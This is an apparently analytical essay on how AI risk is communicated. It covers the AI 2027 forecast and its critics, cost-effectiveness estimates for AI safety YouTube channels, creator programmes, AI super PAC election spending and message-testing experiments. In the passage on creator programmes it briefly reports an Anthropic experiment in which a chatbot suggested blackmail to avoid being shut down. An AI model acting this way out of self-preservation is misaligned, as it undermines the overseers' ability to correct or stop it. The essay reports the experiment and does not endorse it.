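The later update also shows how much such dates depend on a few estimates. One simple version of the model is based on uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes an AI company's programmers. In this version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, the doubling time is 5 months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

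But Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 4. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derive from the company's surveys, the wait is only about 9 months. If the true uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait at his doubling time is nearly four years. Two more elaborate methods gave dates close to those from uplift. This somewhat reassured the authors, but they concede that they may have chosen estimates that fitted their existing views.

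In the same update they clarified that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically possible, without governments slowing it down. Earlier supplements had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, though some authors were explicitly assuming there would be none. For an official deciding whether to slow AI down, this matters at least as much as the difference between a mode and a median.

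### Checking the story against events

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The race between companies was also closer than predicted, with a lead of 0 to 2 months instead of 3 to 9. The predictions for uplift scored especially badly, partly because the project had started from too high an estimate for early 2025.

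The later update raised the pace to between 70% and 90%, but the authors had dropped some old predictions and changed how they measured uplift, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Their biggest error was about the public salience of AI. In 2025, when 1% of Americans named climate change as the country's most important problem, they had defended a prediction that 4% would name AI in 2027. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, though they still think AI has become much more salient and that they may have picked a poor measure. The scenario also has the Chinese government merging its AI projects in mid-2026, but they saw no sign of that.

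*AI 2027* deserves credit for making predictions specific enough to grade. But a good score for 2025 mostly shows that existing trends continued, because the scenario largely extrapolated them for that year. It places the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027, and neither the 2025 score nor results on AI tests can settle in advance whether that will happen. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about AGI, because one of them considers the scores weaker evidence about it.

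FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed the most cautious estimates to the original project, reviewed the scenario in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The reviewer had found the scenario farfetched in 2025, but a year later thought many of its details were "scarily close" to reality. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic described the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview in much the same way. Anthropic also restricted access to Mythos, as the fictional company OpenBrain does with one of its models. In the story, the American defence department hires the leading AI company, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025.

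Some of the other matches are looser. In the story, officials or managers sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers". In reality, the Pentagon labelled all of Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's models, and a judge blocked the label. A long story contains so many claims that anyone looking for matches will find some, and the reviewer accepts that a story's accuracy is hard to measure. FutureSearch changed its own forecast modestly, moving its date for AI that outperforms the best human programmers from 2032 to 2031.

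### The critics

When the scenario came out, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science." When Kokotajlo's longer forecasts became widely known in late 2025, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States had built its AI policy around a fantasy. He complained that leading podcasts had promoted the scenario without airing dissent, and that stories of imminent AGI help AI companies raise money. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was also angry and felt the authors had misled him.

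The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027 and that forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. The subtitle of their April 2026 update is "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

Later events weakened part of Marcus's case. Marcus took the longer forecasts as a sign that even Kokotajlo doubted AGI would come this decade, but within months Kokotajlo had moved back towards his earlier dates. METR's figures from November 2026 also make it harder to describe fast progress as a myth. Marcus's prediction that AGI will not arrive before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 is still open. He also thought events were very unlikely to go exactly as AI 2027 describes, which its authors accept.

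Marcus's belief that the scenario shaped American policy is harder to assess. The evidence for it is that Washington's talking points resemble the scenario's, but officials could have picked up the same ideas from AI companies, which were also predicting AGI within a few years. If Marcus is right, the scenario had a large effect that its authors may not have wanted, because a government that fears China and expects AGI soon may hurry to develop it.

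Krishnan's complaint seems fair as a criticism of the title, but not of the authors' honesty. Anyone who read Alexander's announcement knew on the first day that the lead author's median was 2028. But the authors wanted to reach busy people, and should have expected many of them to remember little besides the title. Their reply about updating doesn't address this problem, because the title was misleading even before anyone revised the forecast.

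More technical critics had more effect. One of them, Peter Johnson, wrote that the original timelines model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus", because the model allowed each doubling of the time horizon to be quicker than the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months in total. The model therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length after five years, no matter how short the tasks it starts with. The authors admitted that they had built this feature in a "quick-and-dirty" way, though they still think the trend could speed up. Corrections to the model were among Lifland's reasons for moving from 2031 to 2033.

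Steve Newman of the Golden Gate Institute questioned the speed of the intelligence explosion in AI 2027. The scenario estimates that humans alone would need about a hundred years of research to reach superintelligence, and it expects AI to compress this into about one. Newman argued that if even 5% of the research can't be sped up, that part will still take five years. Its authors endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that AI better than the best human researchers could do every task humans now do, so the limit would be the computing power available for experiments. Nobody will be able to settle the disagreement until AI can do most of the research.

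### Whether a nearer date moves people

A scenario that presents the danger as near might be worth its inaccuracies if it made people want action. The best test so far is discouraging. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing people in a wide range of jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), while a control group read no forecast. All four groups then answered questions about their worries and about policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

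Reading any of the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment on average, but the nearer dates generally had no more effect than the distant one. None of the forecasts changed people's views on policy. UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss, perhaps because people found that date more believable. The difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups may be due to chance, so this doesn't show that the later date worried people more. The press release also says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but the study did not find this.

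The experiment took place in March 2024, a year before *AI 2027* came out, and concerned jobs rather than extinction. Its participants read a short passage, whereas readers of the scenario spend an hour or more with a plot and characters. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effect of dates but not of stories. It does count against the idea that an early date makes a warning effective. If that idea is wrong, *AI 2027* could have used a later date with little loss of effect.

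### What it costs to admit uncertainty

Communicators often leave out their uncertainty because they fear people will trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments on 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People who saw a range around a figure recognised that it was less certain, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Vague verbal warnings, such as a statement that the true number could be higher or lower, reduced trust more than numerical ranges did.

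Stating uncertainty can also protect a forecaster who turns out to be wrong. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had people decide whether to pay for salting roads using overnight temperature forecasts. People who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more, and errors in the forecasts did less harm. If the public had known Kokotajlo's range from the beginning, a two-year shift within it might not have been news.

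These results may not carry over fully to AGI, because nobody can put a firm upper limit on when it will arrive. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Lauren Howe and colleagues, 2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when a prediction of sea-level rise came with a best and a worst case. The benefit disappeared when the scientists added that storms could make the effects impossible to predict fully. An AGI forecast that ends in "later or never" is closer to the prediction with the storm caveat than to the one with only a best and a worst case.

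Another problem with stories is that each added detail makes them less likely to be true but can make them feel more likely. A range in the introduction may not fix this. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group of participants how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the next year, and another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

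The features that got people to read *AI 2027* also made it easy to take too literally. Three stories, with fast, moderate and slow progress, would convey the range much better, but Lifland told AXRP that moving even one story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The authors offered prizes for other people's scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. An easier fix would have been to add a subtitle that described the story as a fast case and gave the median forecast.

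In July 2026 the group published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of careful work. This time the year is part of a recommendation, and the group expects AGI much sooner if governments do nothing. Someone who knows only the two titles could easily conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back by thirteen years.

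## Online video and the attempt to measure value for money

Several YouTube channels retold the story of *AI 2027*. The video from 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context cost about 126,000 dollars, including staff time. Donors pay for much of the video work on AI risk, but for years they had no public way to compare channels. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) made a first attempt at such a comparison, following the example of GiveWell, which publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for global health charities. Chen works at Manifund, a platform through which donors fund projects, and Abramovitch chooses some of its grants. Manifund had already funded AI safety videos, so the two were not entirely independent.

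### Views, minutes and weights

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. A video's total is

views × length in minutes × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm*

and dividing a channel's total by its costs gives a figure per dollar. Abramovitch took views and lengths from YouTube and asked creators for their viewing data. Where he got none, he assumed that people watched 33% of a video on average. Costs include a market salary for anyone who worked unpaid, since that person could have been earning money elsewhere. Income from advertisements and sponsors counts against the costs.

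*Qa* is the quality of the audience, meaning how much influence, money or talent the viewers have. A person picked at random from the world scores 1. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the American president might score a billion.

*Qf*, the fidelity of the message, covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The reference point is an average video by Robert Miles, one of the earliest YouTubers on AI safety. If someone would trade four minutes of another video for one minute of a Miles video, the other video scores 0.25.

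Message alignment (*Qm*) measures how closely a video's message matches what the rater wants viewers to hear. It ranges from 1 for a full match to −1 for the exact opposite. A rater who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause.

Abramovitch set the weights himself, after watching many of the videos and discussing them with Chen. He also asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. Miles's audience therefore got a 12, while the audience of Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, got a 4. But Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco co-working space and a social event, and he accepts that this biased the answers.

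Multiplying three subjective numbers can produce very large differences. One minute of Miles's videos counted the same as 60 minutes of The Inside View, a YouTube channel run by Michaël Trazzi. Trazzi pointed out that the channel's second most watched video is an interview with Miles.

### One film, several scores

*Writing Doom* is a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. A reader commenting on the cost-effectiveness post worked out its score from 507,000 views, on the assumption that the average viewer watched a third of it:

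507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

The reader didn't know what the film had cost, so they used the 20,000 dollars it had won in a contest instead. That gives 228 viewer-minutes per dollar, before any quality weights are applied.

Trazzi believes that Shepherd spent less than 20,000 dollars and perhaps less than 10,000. A cost below 10,000 dollars would raise the score to at least 456. If counting unpaid work at market rates brought the cost to 60,000 dollars, the score would be 76. At the original cost, the score would be 82 if people watched only 12% of the film, the average for Trazzi's most viewed podcasts.

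The weights matter just as much. A donor who gave the film 4 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 1 for alignment would raise the original figure from 228 to 456. Another who gave it 2, 0.3 and 0.5 would lower the figure to 68. Their estimates of the film's value would differ almost sevenfold, even though the two donors could agree on every fact about it.

### How the channels compared

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. AI Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, did best, as did well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

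For comparison, paying people the average global income to watch videos would buy about 10 minutes of viewing per dollar, and advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl would buy about 8. These benchmarks exclude production costs. They also aren't weighted for quality, except in one version of the Super Bowl figure, which is tripled for an American audience. Part of the channels' advantage therefore comes from the quality weights.

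Creators soon found errors. Trazzi, who also posts short clips on TikTok, said that Abramovitch had underestimated the clips' viewing time by a factor of ten and put their cost at 24,000 dollars instead of 8,000. Trazzi's corrections raised the score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch refused to lower the cost. He counted 13 weeks of work at 2,000 dollars a week, or 26,000 dollars, and argued that creators could otherwise look efficient by not paying themselves. At that cost, Trazzi's score was 160 before quality weights. Abramovitch's weights for the clips multiplied to about 0.1, which would reduce the score to 16, while Trazzi's revised weights multiplied to about 1, which would leave it almost unchanged.

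Miles objected too. Abramovitch had estimated his costs at $1 million over ten years, but Miles had received only about $300,000 in grants. The estimate also left out his popular videos for another channel, Computerphile. Miles calculated that his cost-effectiveness was 12.5 to 14.8 times as high as the post implied, though this counts the years he funded himself as costing nothing.

Michael Dickens, another commenter, used the original data to re-rank the channels without quality weights, once by views per dollar alone and once by a combination of views and minutes.

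| Channel | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Species | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 4 | 3 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| The Inside View | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 9 | 9 |
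| Doom Debates | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The podcast's position in the table is unreliable because Abramovitch set a rough cost estimate against 17 million views for the institute's whole channel, while Trazzi found only about a million for the podcast itself. The main change in the table is TikTok's fall from first to fifth when minutes are counted, so whether short clips are a bargain depends mostly on the unit chosen.

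The list also leaves out channels that started and failed, so it overstates what the average new channel would achieve. It can still help a donor choose between existing channels.

### What a minute of watching is worth

Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour of in-depth video, even though the latter adds up to more total viewing time. Abramovitch replied that he would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it, and asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video of a minute or less.

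Drew Spartz, who makes AI Species, noted that short clips earn 10 to 100 times less advertising revenue per view than long videos, and he takes this as a sign that short clips have little influence on people. But a ten-minute video lasts 20 times as long as a 30-second clip, so much of the gap could reflect watch time. If so, the difference in ad revenue supports counting minutes watched, but gives less reason to treat a minute of TikTok as worse than a minute of YouTube.

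A more basic objection is that people can watch a video without understanding it. One commenter compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. Of the steps from exposure to enforcement, viewer-minutes measure the first, and the fidelity weight is one person's guess about the second. Abramovitch agrees that minutes are an imperfect proxy for engagement.

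The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about AI risk, says that in its surveys an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk after seeing one of its media items, and that the change lasted. The group combined such rates with audience figures to estimate that it had persuaded 1.8 million people. But the rates come from survey participants who were shown the items, and the founder concedes that the audience figures may be too high.

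In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) argues for counting actions instead. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video whose sole purpose was to get viewers to email their representatives, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations got 1.4 million views, but Trazzi believes it led to far fewer emails, and even 2,000 would have been a rate of 0.14%.

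Trazzi proposes replacing minutes with successful actions per view, and adding weights for originality and for work that few others are doing. This would favour videos that ask viewers to do something quick. Trazzi admits it could be short-sighted, because a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Abramovitch also says he ultimately wants to buy actions such as career changes, protests and letters. The two disagree mainly about whether minutes or emails are the better early sign of these actions.

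They also disagree about paid views. Trazzi noticed that some podcasts had paid for views and attracted very few likes, and argued that their scores mostly reflect the price of YouTube advertising. Abramovitch answered that the costs already include the advertising, and that paying to distribute a video can be as sensible as paying to make it. Chen agreed with critics that people who see a paid advertisement are usually less interested than those who choose to watch. The formula could allow for this with a lower audience weight, but someone would first have to find out which views a channel had bought.

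### Programmes that train and pay creators

Abramovitch wrote that the estimates should not cause large shifts in funding. Mox, the co-working space where he had questioned people, was less cautious. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a paid three-month programme for twenty people under the heading "An opportunity for attention arbitrage". It puts the return at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and calls this remarkably efficient, without questioning what a minute is worth.

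By 2026 several programmes supported media work about AI. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the Frame Fellowship, which supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects since 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI paid established channels to cover AI risk. One of the resulting videos got 1.6 million views, while everything on ControlAI's own channel got about 8,000 views in total over two years.

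Spartz told an audience at the Frame Fellowship about a video that flopped until he changed its title. The video covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The new title may have been defensible, but it drew attention to the most alarming detail in the paper. Measured in viewer-minutes per dollar, the change would count as a huge improvement unless the rater lowered the fidelity weight.

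The most unusual programme was a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026, which Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* described from the inside. Nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on extinction risk from AI, paid part of the cost. The organisers told participants that their videos didn't have to cover AI but couldn't be carelessly misinformed or needlessly cruel. They hoped the creators would build trusting audiences and perhaps help with AI safety later.

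One organiser hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would, but the organisers had not finished assessing the results when Transformer published its account. Most participants never had a video go viral. One video, which disputed common claims about how much water data centres use, got more than 6 million views. The most watched video was a joke about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend, so a count of total views would include many for a video that was not about AI safety.

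The videos varied a lot in subject and style, but much less in what they concluded about extinction. An organiser said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking the risk seriously, yet Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The reporter saw only some of the output, since 60 people posting daily would have made about 1,800 videos. The narrow range may also reflect who applied, because few people who dismiss the danger would join a bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us. The organisers deliberately gave up control over content, but this did not produce an open debate about their central claim.

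Established creators may keep more independence. Hank Green, whose channel SciShow ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Washington Post that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He had also interviewed critics of AI hype in unsponsored videos on his personal channel. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow whose audience was about 70% women, mostly discussed AI in relation to work.

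### Who has to say who paid

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose own firm had just finished an eight-week course for content creators, dismissed the Berkeley bootcamp's organisers as part of a grift "fueled by unaccountable dark money". When Transformer's reporter asked about the accusation of manufacturing a grassroots movement, one participant said it did fit the technical definition.

Dark money usually means political spending by organisations that don't have to name their donors. The bootcamp's main institutional backer was publicly known, but someone watching a clip on TikTok might not know that its maker was living in free accommodation. A sponsorship label works well when a sponsor simply pays for a video, but less well for training, housing and friendships that may influence what a creator says for years.

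Industry groups have paid creators less openly. In WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*, Lorenz (2026) reported on an Instagram video in which Melissa Strahle, who has 1.4 million followers, called for investment in American AI. Strahle labelled the video an advertisement but didn't say who had paid for it. The money came from Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the industry-backed political group Leading the Future.

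A later investigation, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, alleges that companies or groups "likely" paid more than 80 influencers on X to promote articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. Most of the posts didn't mention sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. That post is good evidence of one payment. The other payments are inferred from a pattern of posts, so people who repeat the claim should keep the word "likely".

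### Election spending for and against AI rules

These creator programmes spend far less than AI companies and their investors put into American politics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise unlimited sums for its own election spending, and it opposes rules it thinks would hold back AI. Using federal filings, Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that the committee had received 125 million dollars from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. At 100,000 dollars a month, the Future of Life Institute's media programme would spend about 1% of that sum in a year.

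Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to the group in February and another $20 million in July. The company said the gifts were for public education and policy work, and the group could not use them to influence elections. In a July press release quoted by Axios, the company also listed raising the "salience" of the debate as an aim.

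Public First Action has separately given about $24 million to three super PACs. Anthropic's restriction may keep its own money out of the super PACs, but money for education can free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

Much of this spending did nothing to inform voters about AI. Koltai analysed more than 300 online advertising campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention it. Advertisements funded by Leading the Future praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA" and a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Public First Action's network likewise changed its message about Trump to suit its audience. Both sides were trying to elect lawmakers friendly to them without first increasing public understanding of AI or the salience of the issue.

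Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on a single Democratic primary in New York, for or against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June but said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026), though a losing candidate has reasons to see it that way. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was.

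*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the super PACs backed also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had spent 250 million dollars, and that most of their money in competitive races had supported candidates who lost. These losses are consistent with Kalla and Broockman's finding that campaign contact in general elections has an average effect of about zero. They don't show that the advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how the candidates would have done without them.

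Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Other accusations concern fake journalists and fake accounts. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes Acutus, a news site on which only three of 94 articles seemed to have human authors. PauseAI relies on an investigation by Model Republic and says the site's ownership appears to trace back to OpenAI. Tech Oversight (2026), another campaign group, says Leading the Future is behind the site. The evidence of automated writing is fairly specific, since an "AI interviewer" appears in the site's own records, but it is less certain who ran the site, since the two groups give different accounts.

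According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't contradict this. But Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that one of the super PAC's operatives had called OpenAI a "corporate funder" with "a say".

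The source of the automated accounts on X is even less clear. Wiblin says someone is funding large numbers of them to make opposition to AI regulation look popular, but acknowledges that nobody knows for sure who. Wiblin thinks the accounts probably mislead journalists and officials who spend a lot of time on the site, but gives no measurement of the effect.

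## Experiments on which messages about AI move people

The election advertisements could leave AI out because their funders mainly wanted to choose who sat in Congress. Campaigners who want voters to demand safeguards have to talk about AI itself and decide which of its possible harms to raise first. Several groups have run experiments to help with that choice. Two of the experiments ranked a range of harms. Human extinction came last in both, but the top-ranked harm differed.

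### Eleven harms and a petition

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reported on a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about the harms of AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. In ZNetwork's *The Data Center Fight Is Going Global*, the organisation says it tested 11 arguments, including ones about environmental damage, job losses, surveillance, biased algorithms and extinction.

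On the trial's mobilisation index, which runs from 0 to 100, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Job losses are what people most often mention unprompted, so a campaigner who chose a message from an ordinary opinion poll might well choose the wrong one.

The top score on the index is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers set the scale by the best argument. If so, the 58 for job losses measures that argument's effect relative to the environmental one, not the percentage of people willing to act. Suppose the index is proportional to the gain in people's willingness to act, measured on a 100-point scale. If the environmental argument added 10 points, the extinction argument added 1.4. If the environmental argument added only 1 point, the extinction argument added 0.14. The index scores would be 100 and 14 in both cases, but the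 choice of message would matter a good deal in the first and hardly at all in the second.

By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had also signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines people who had read different arguments, and some of them would have signed without reading any. If 22% would sign with no argument, for example, the arguments account for only the few percentage points above that. Participants also had the petition in front of them, whereas a campaign has to get people to find it.

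If each participant read one argument, about 315 people read each. At a signing rate near 25%, the rates for two arguments would have to differ by about 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The top and bottom of the ranking are therefore more reliable than the order in the middle.

Social Change Lab also reports that anger was more strongly associated with action than fear or anxiety was. Researchers can randomly assign arguments but not emotions, and people who already like to protest may also get angry more easily. The result therefore doesn't show that a campaign would prompt more action by making its audience angrier.

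The organisation has some stake in the subject. In a funding proposal on Manifund, it listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. That fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, and the ZNetwork article presents it as an example to other funders. This doesn't show that the fund paid for or influenced the trial, and preregistration limits how freely researchers can choose their analysis afterwards. The organisation also warned in its proposal that messages which work in an experiment may not mobilise people outside it.

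In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, another team (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment in which negative messages about AI's environmental effects raised support for regulating it. This is evidence that such messages work, but not that they work better than others.

### Making people choose

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which surveyed 1,063 Americans, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The Centre for Future Generations bases its argument about "policy demand" on this survey. The researchers work at the Centre, the Seismic Foundation and the agency Blue State, and they want to mobilise the public.

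Respondents answered 15 questions each. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling reasons to do something like sign a petition or contact a representative. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract the number of times people picked a message as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling. A message picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 500 times would have a net score of 700, or 20% of its appearances.

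Maximum difference scaling stops people from rating every message highly. But it can only rank messages against each other, so the ranking could be the same whether all of them would move people to act or none would.

Asking people which message they prefer relies on them knowing what would move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with Extinction Rebellion that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. The researchers compared an urgent instruction to attend local climate events with a polite invitation. People had said they preferred the polite invitation, but it did worse than the urgent instruction.

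In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs scored highest. The three messages about children also scored very well, and their scores were the most consistent. Existential risk was the lowest-scoring theme overall. The abstract says it was lowest "across all demographics", but the detailed results rank it fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second-lowest in some other groups.

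With only three messages per theme, a single bad one can make a theme look weak. Respondents disliked a mental health message in which an AI "was a good therapist" until it made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero. The three messages on extinction may also have been poor examples, although the low score in the British trial makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

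Comparing the two studies shows how much a ranking depends on which harms the researchers include.

| Harm | ZNetwork and Social Change Lab, Britain | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 100 (first) | Not tested |
| Jobs | 58 | First |
| Relationships | 38 | Not a separate theme |
| Children | Not a separate argument | Among the strongest |
| Extinction | 14 (last) | Last |

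Jobs may have come first in the American survey partly because respondents weren't asked about environmental damage. Other possible reasons are that American workers have less protection, or that people think job losses should motivate them more than they do. Trippenbach and colleagues found some support for the last explanation in focus groups. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

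### Why extinction might be a poor message

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological barriers. First, people avoid reminders of their own death, and according to terror management theory they respond to them by clinging to their existing view of the world and dismissing the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth. If the length of task an AI can do doubles every four months, a one-hour task becomes an eight-hour task after a year and a 64-hour task after two. Someone who expects the same increase each year would predict only 15 hours after two years. Third, people engage more easily with information they can connect to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

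The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that any of these barriers affect how people respond to messages about AI, and their results fit some of the explanations better than others. If reminders of death drove people away, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as messages about extinction, but they did better. Focus group participants also kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. This doesn't refute the theory, because reading about another person's death may not remind people of their own. Underestimating exponential growth should also weaken warnings that AI will soon take people's jobs, but those warnings ranked first.

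The self-reference effect fits better, but it must also explain *The Day After*, which Trippenbach and colleagues count as a success. They answer that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, because nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities and millions of people remembered the Second World War. The distinction is reasonable, but in surveys from 1983 the film's results were much more mixed than the paper assumes.

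Internet searches offer some evidence from outside the survey. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement in May 2023, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose as news of a teenager's suicide caused a large increase in searches for "AI suicide". The timing suggests that this one case drew more people to the subject of regulation than years of general warnings had. However, people may have been curious rather than ready to act, and a death that leads the news for days gets far more exposure than a statement.

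A simpler possibility is that extinction messages fail because they are usually vague. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia rated their concern before and after reading one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than those with statistics. People also found the victim stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis this vividness accounted for the difference in concern.

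Messages about children tend to describe an identifiable victim, while those about extinction tend to involve billions of unnamed people. A test that compares the two is therefore partly comparing a story with an abstraction. To separate the effect of the subject from the effect of vividness, researchers would have to write both a vivid and a dry message on each subject.

### A story about something that had happened

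Focus groups suggest that a concrete example can help even with catastrophic risks. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

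In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Signatures from the heads of AI companies may therefore persuade fewer people than organisers of open letters hope.

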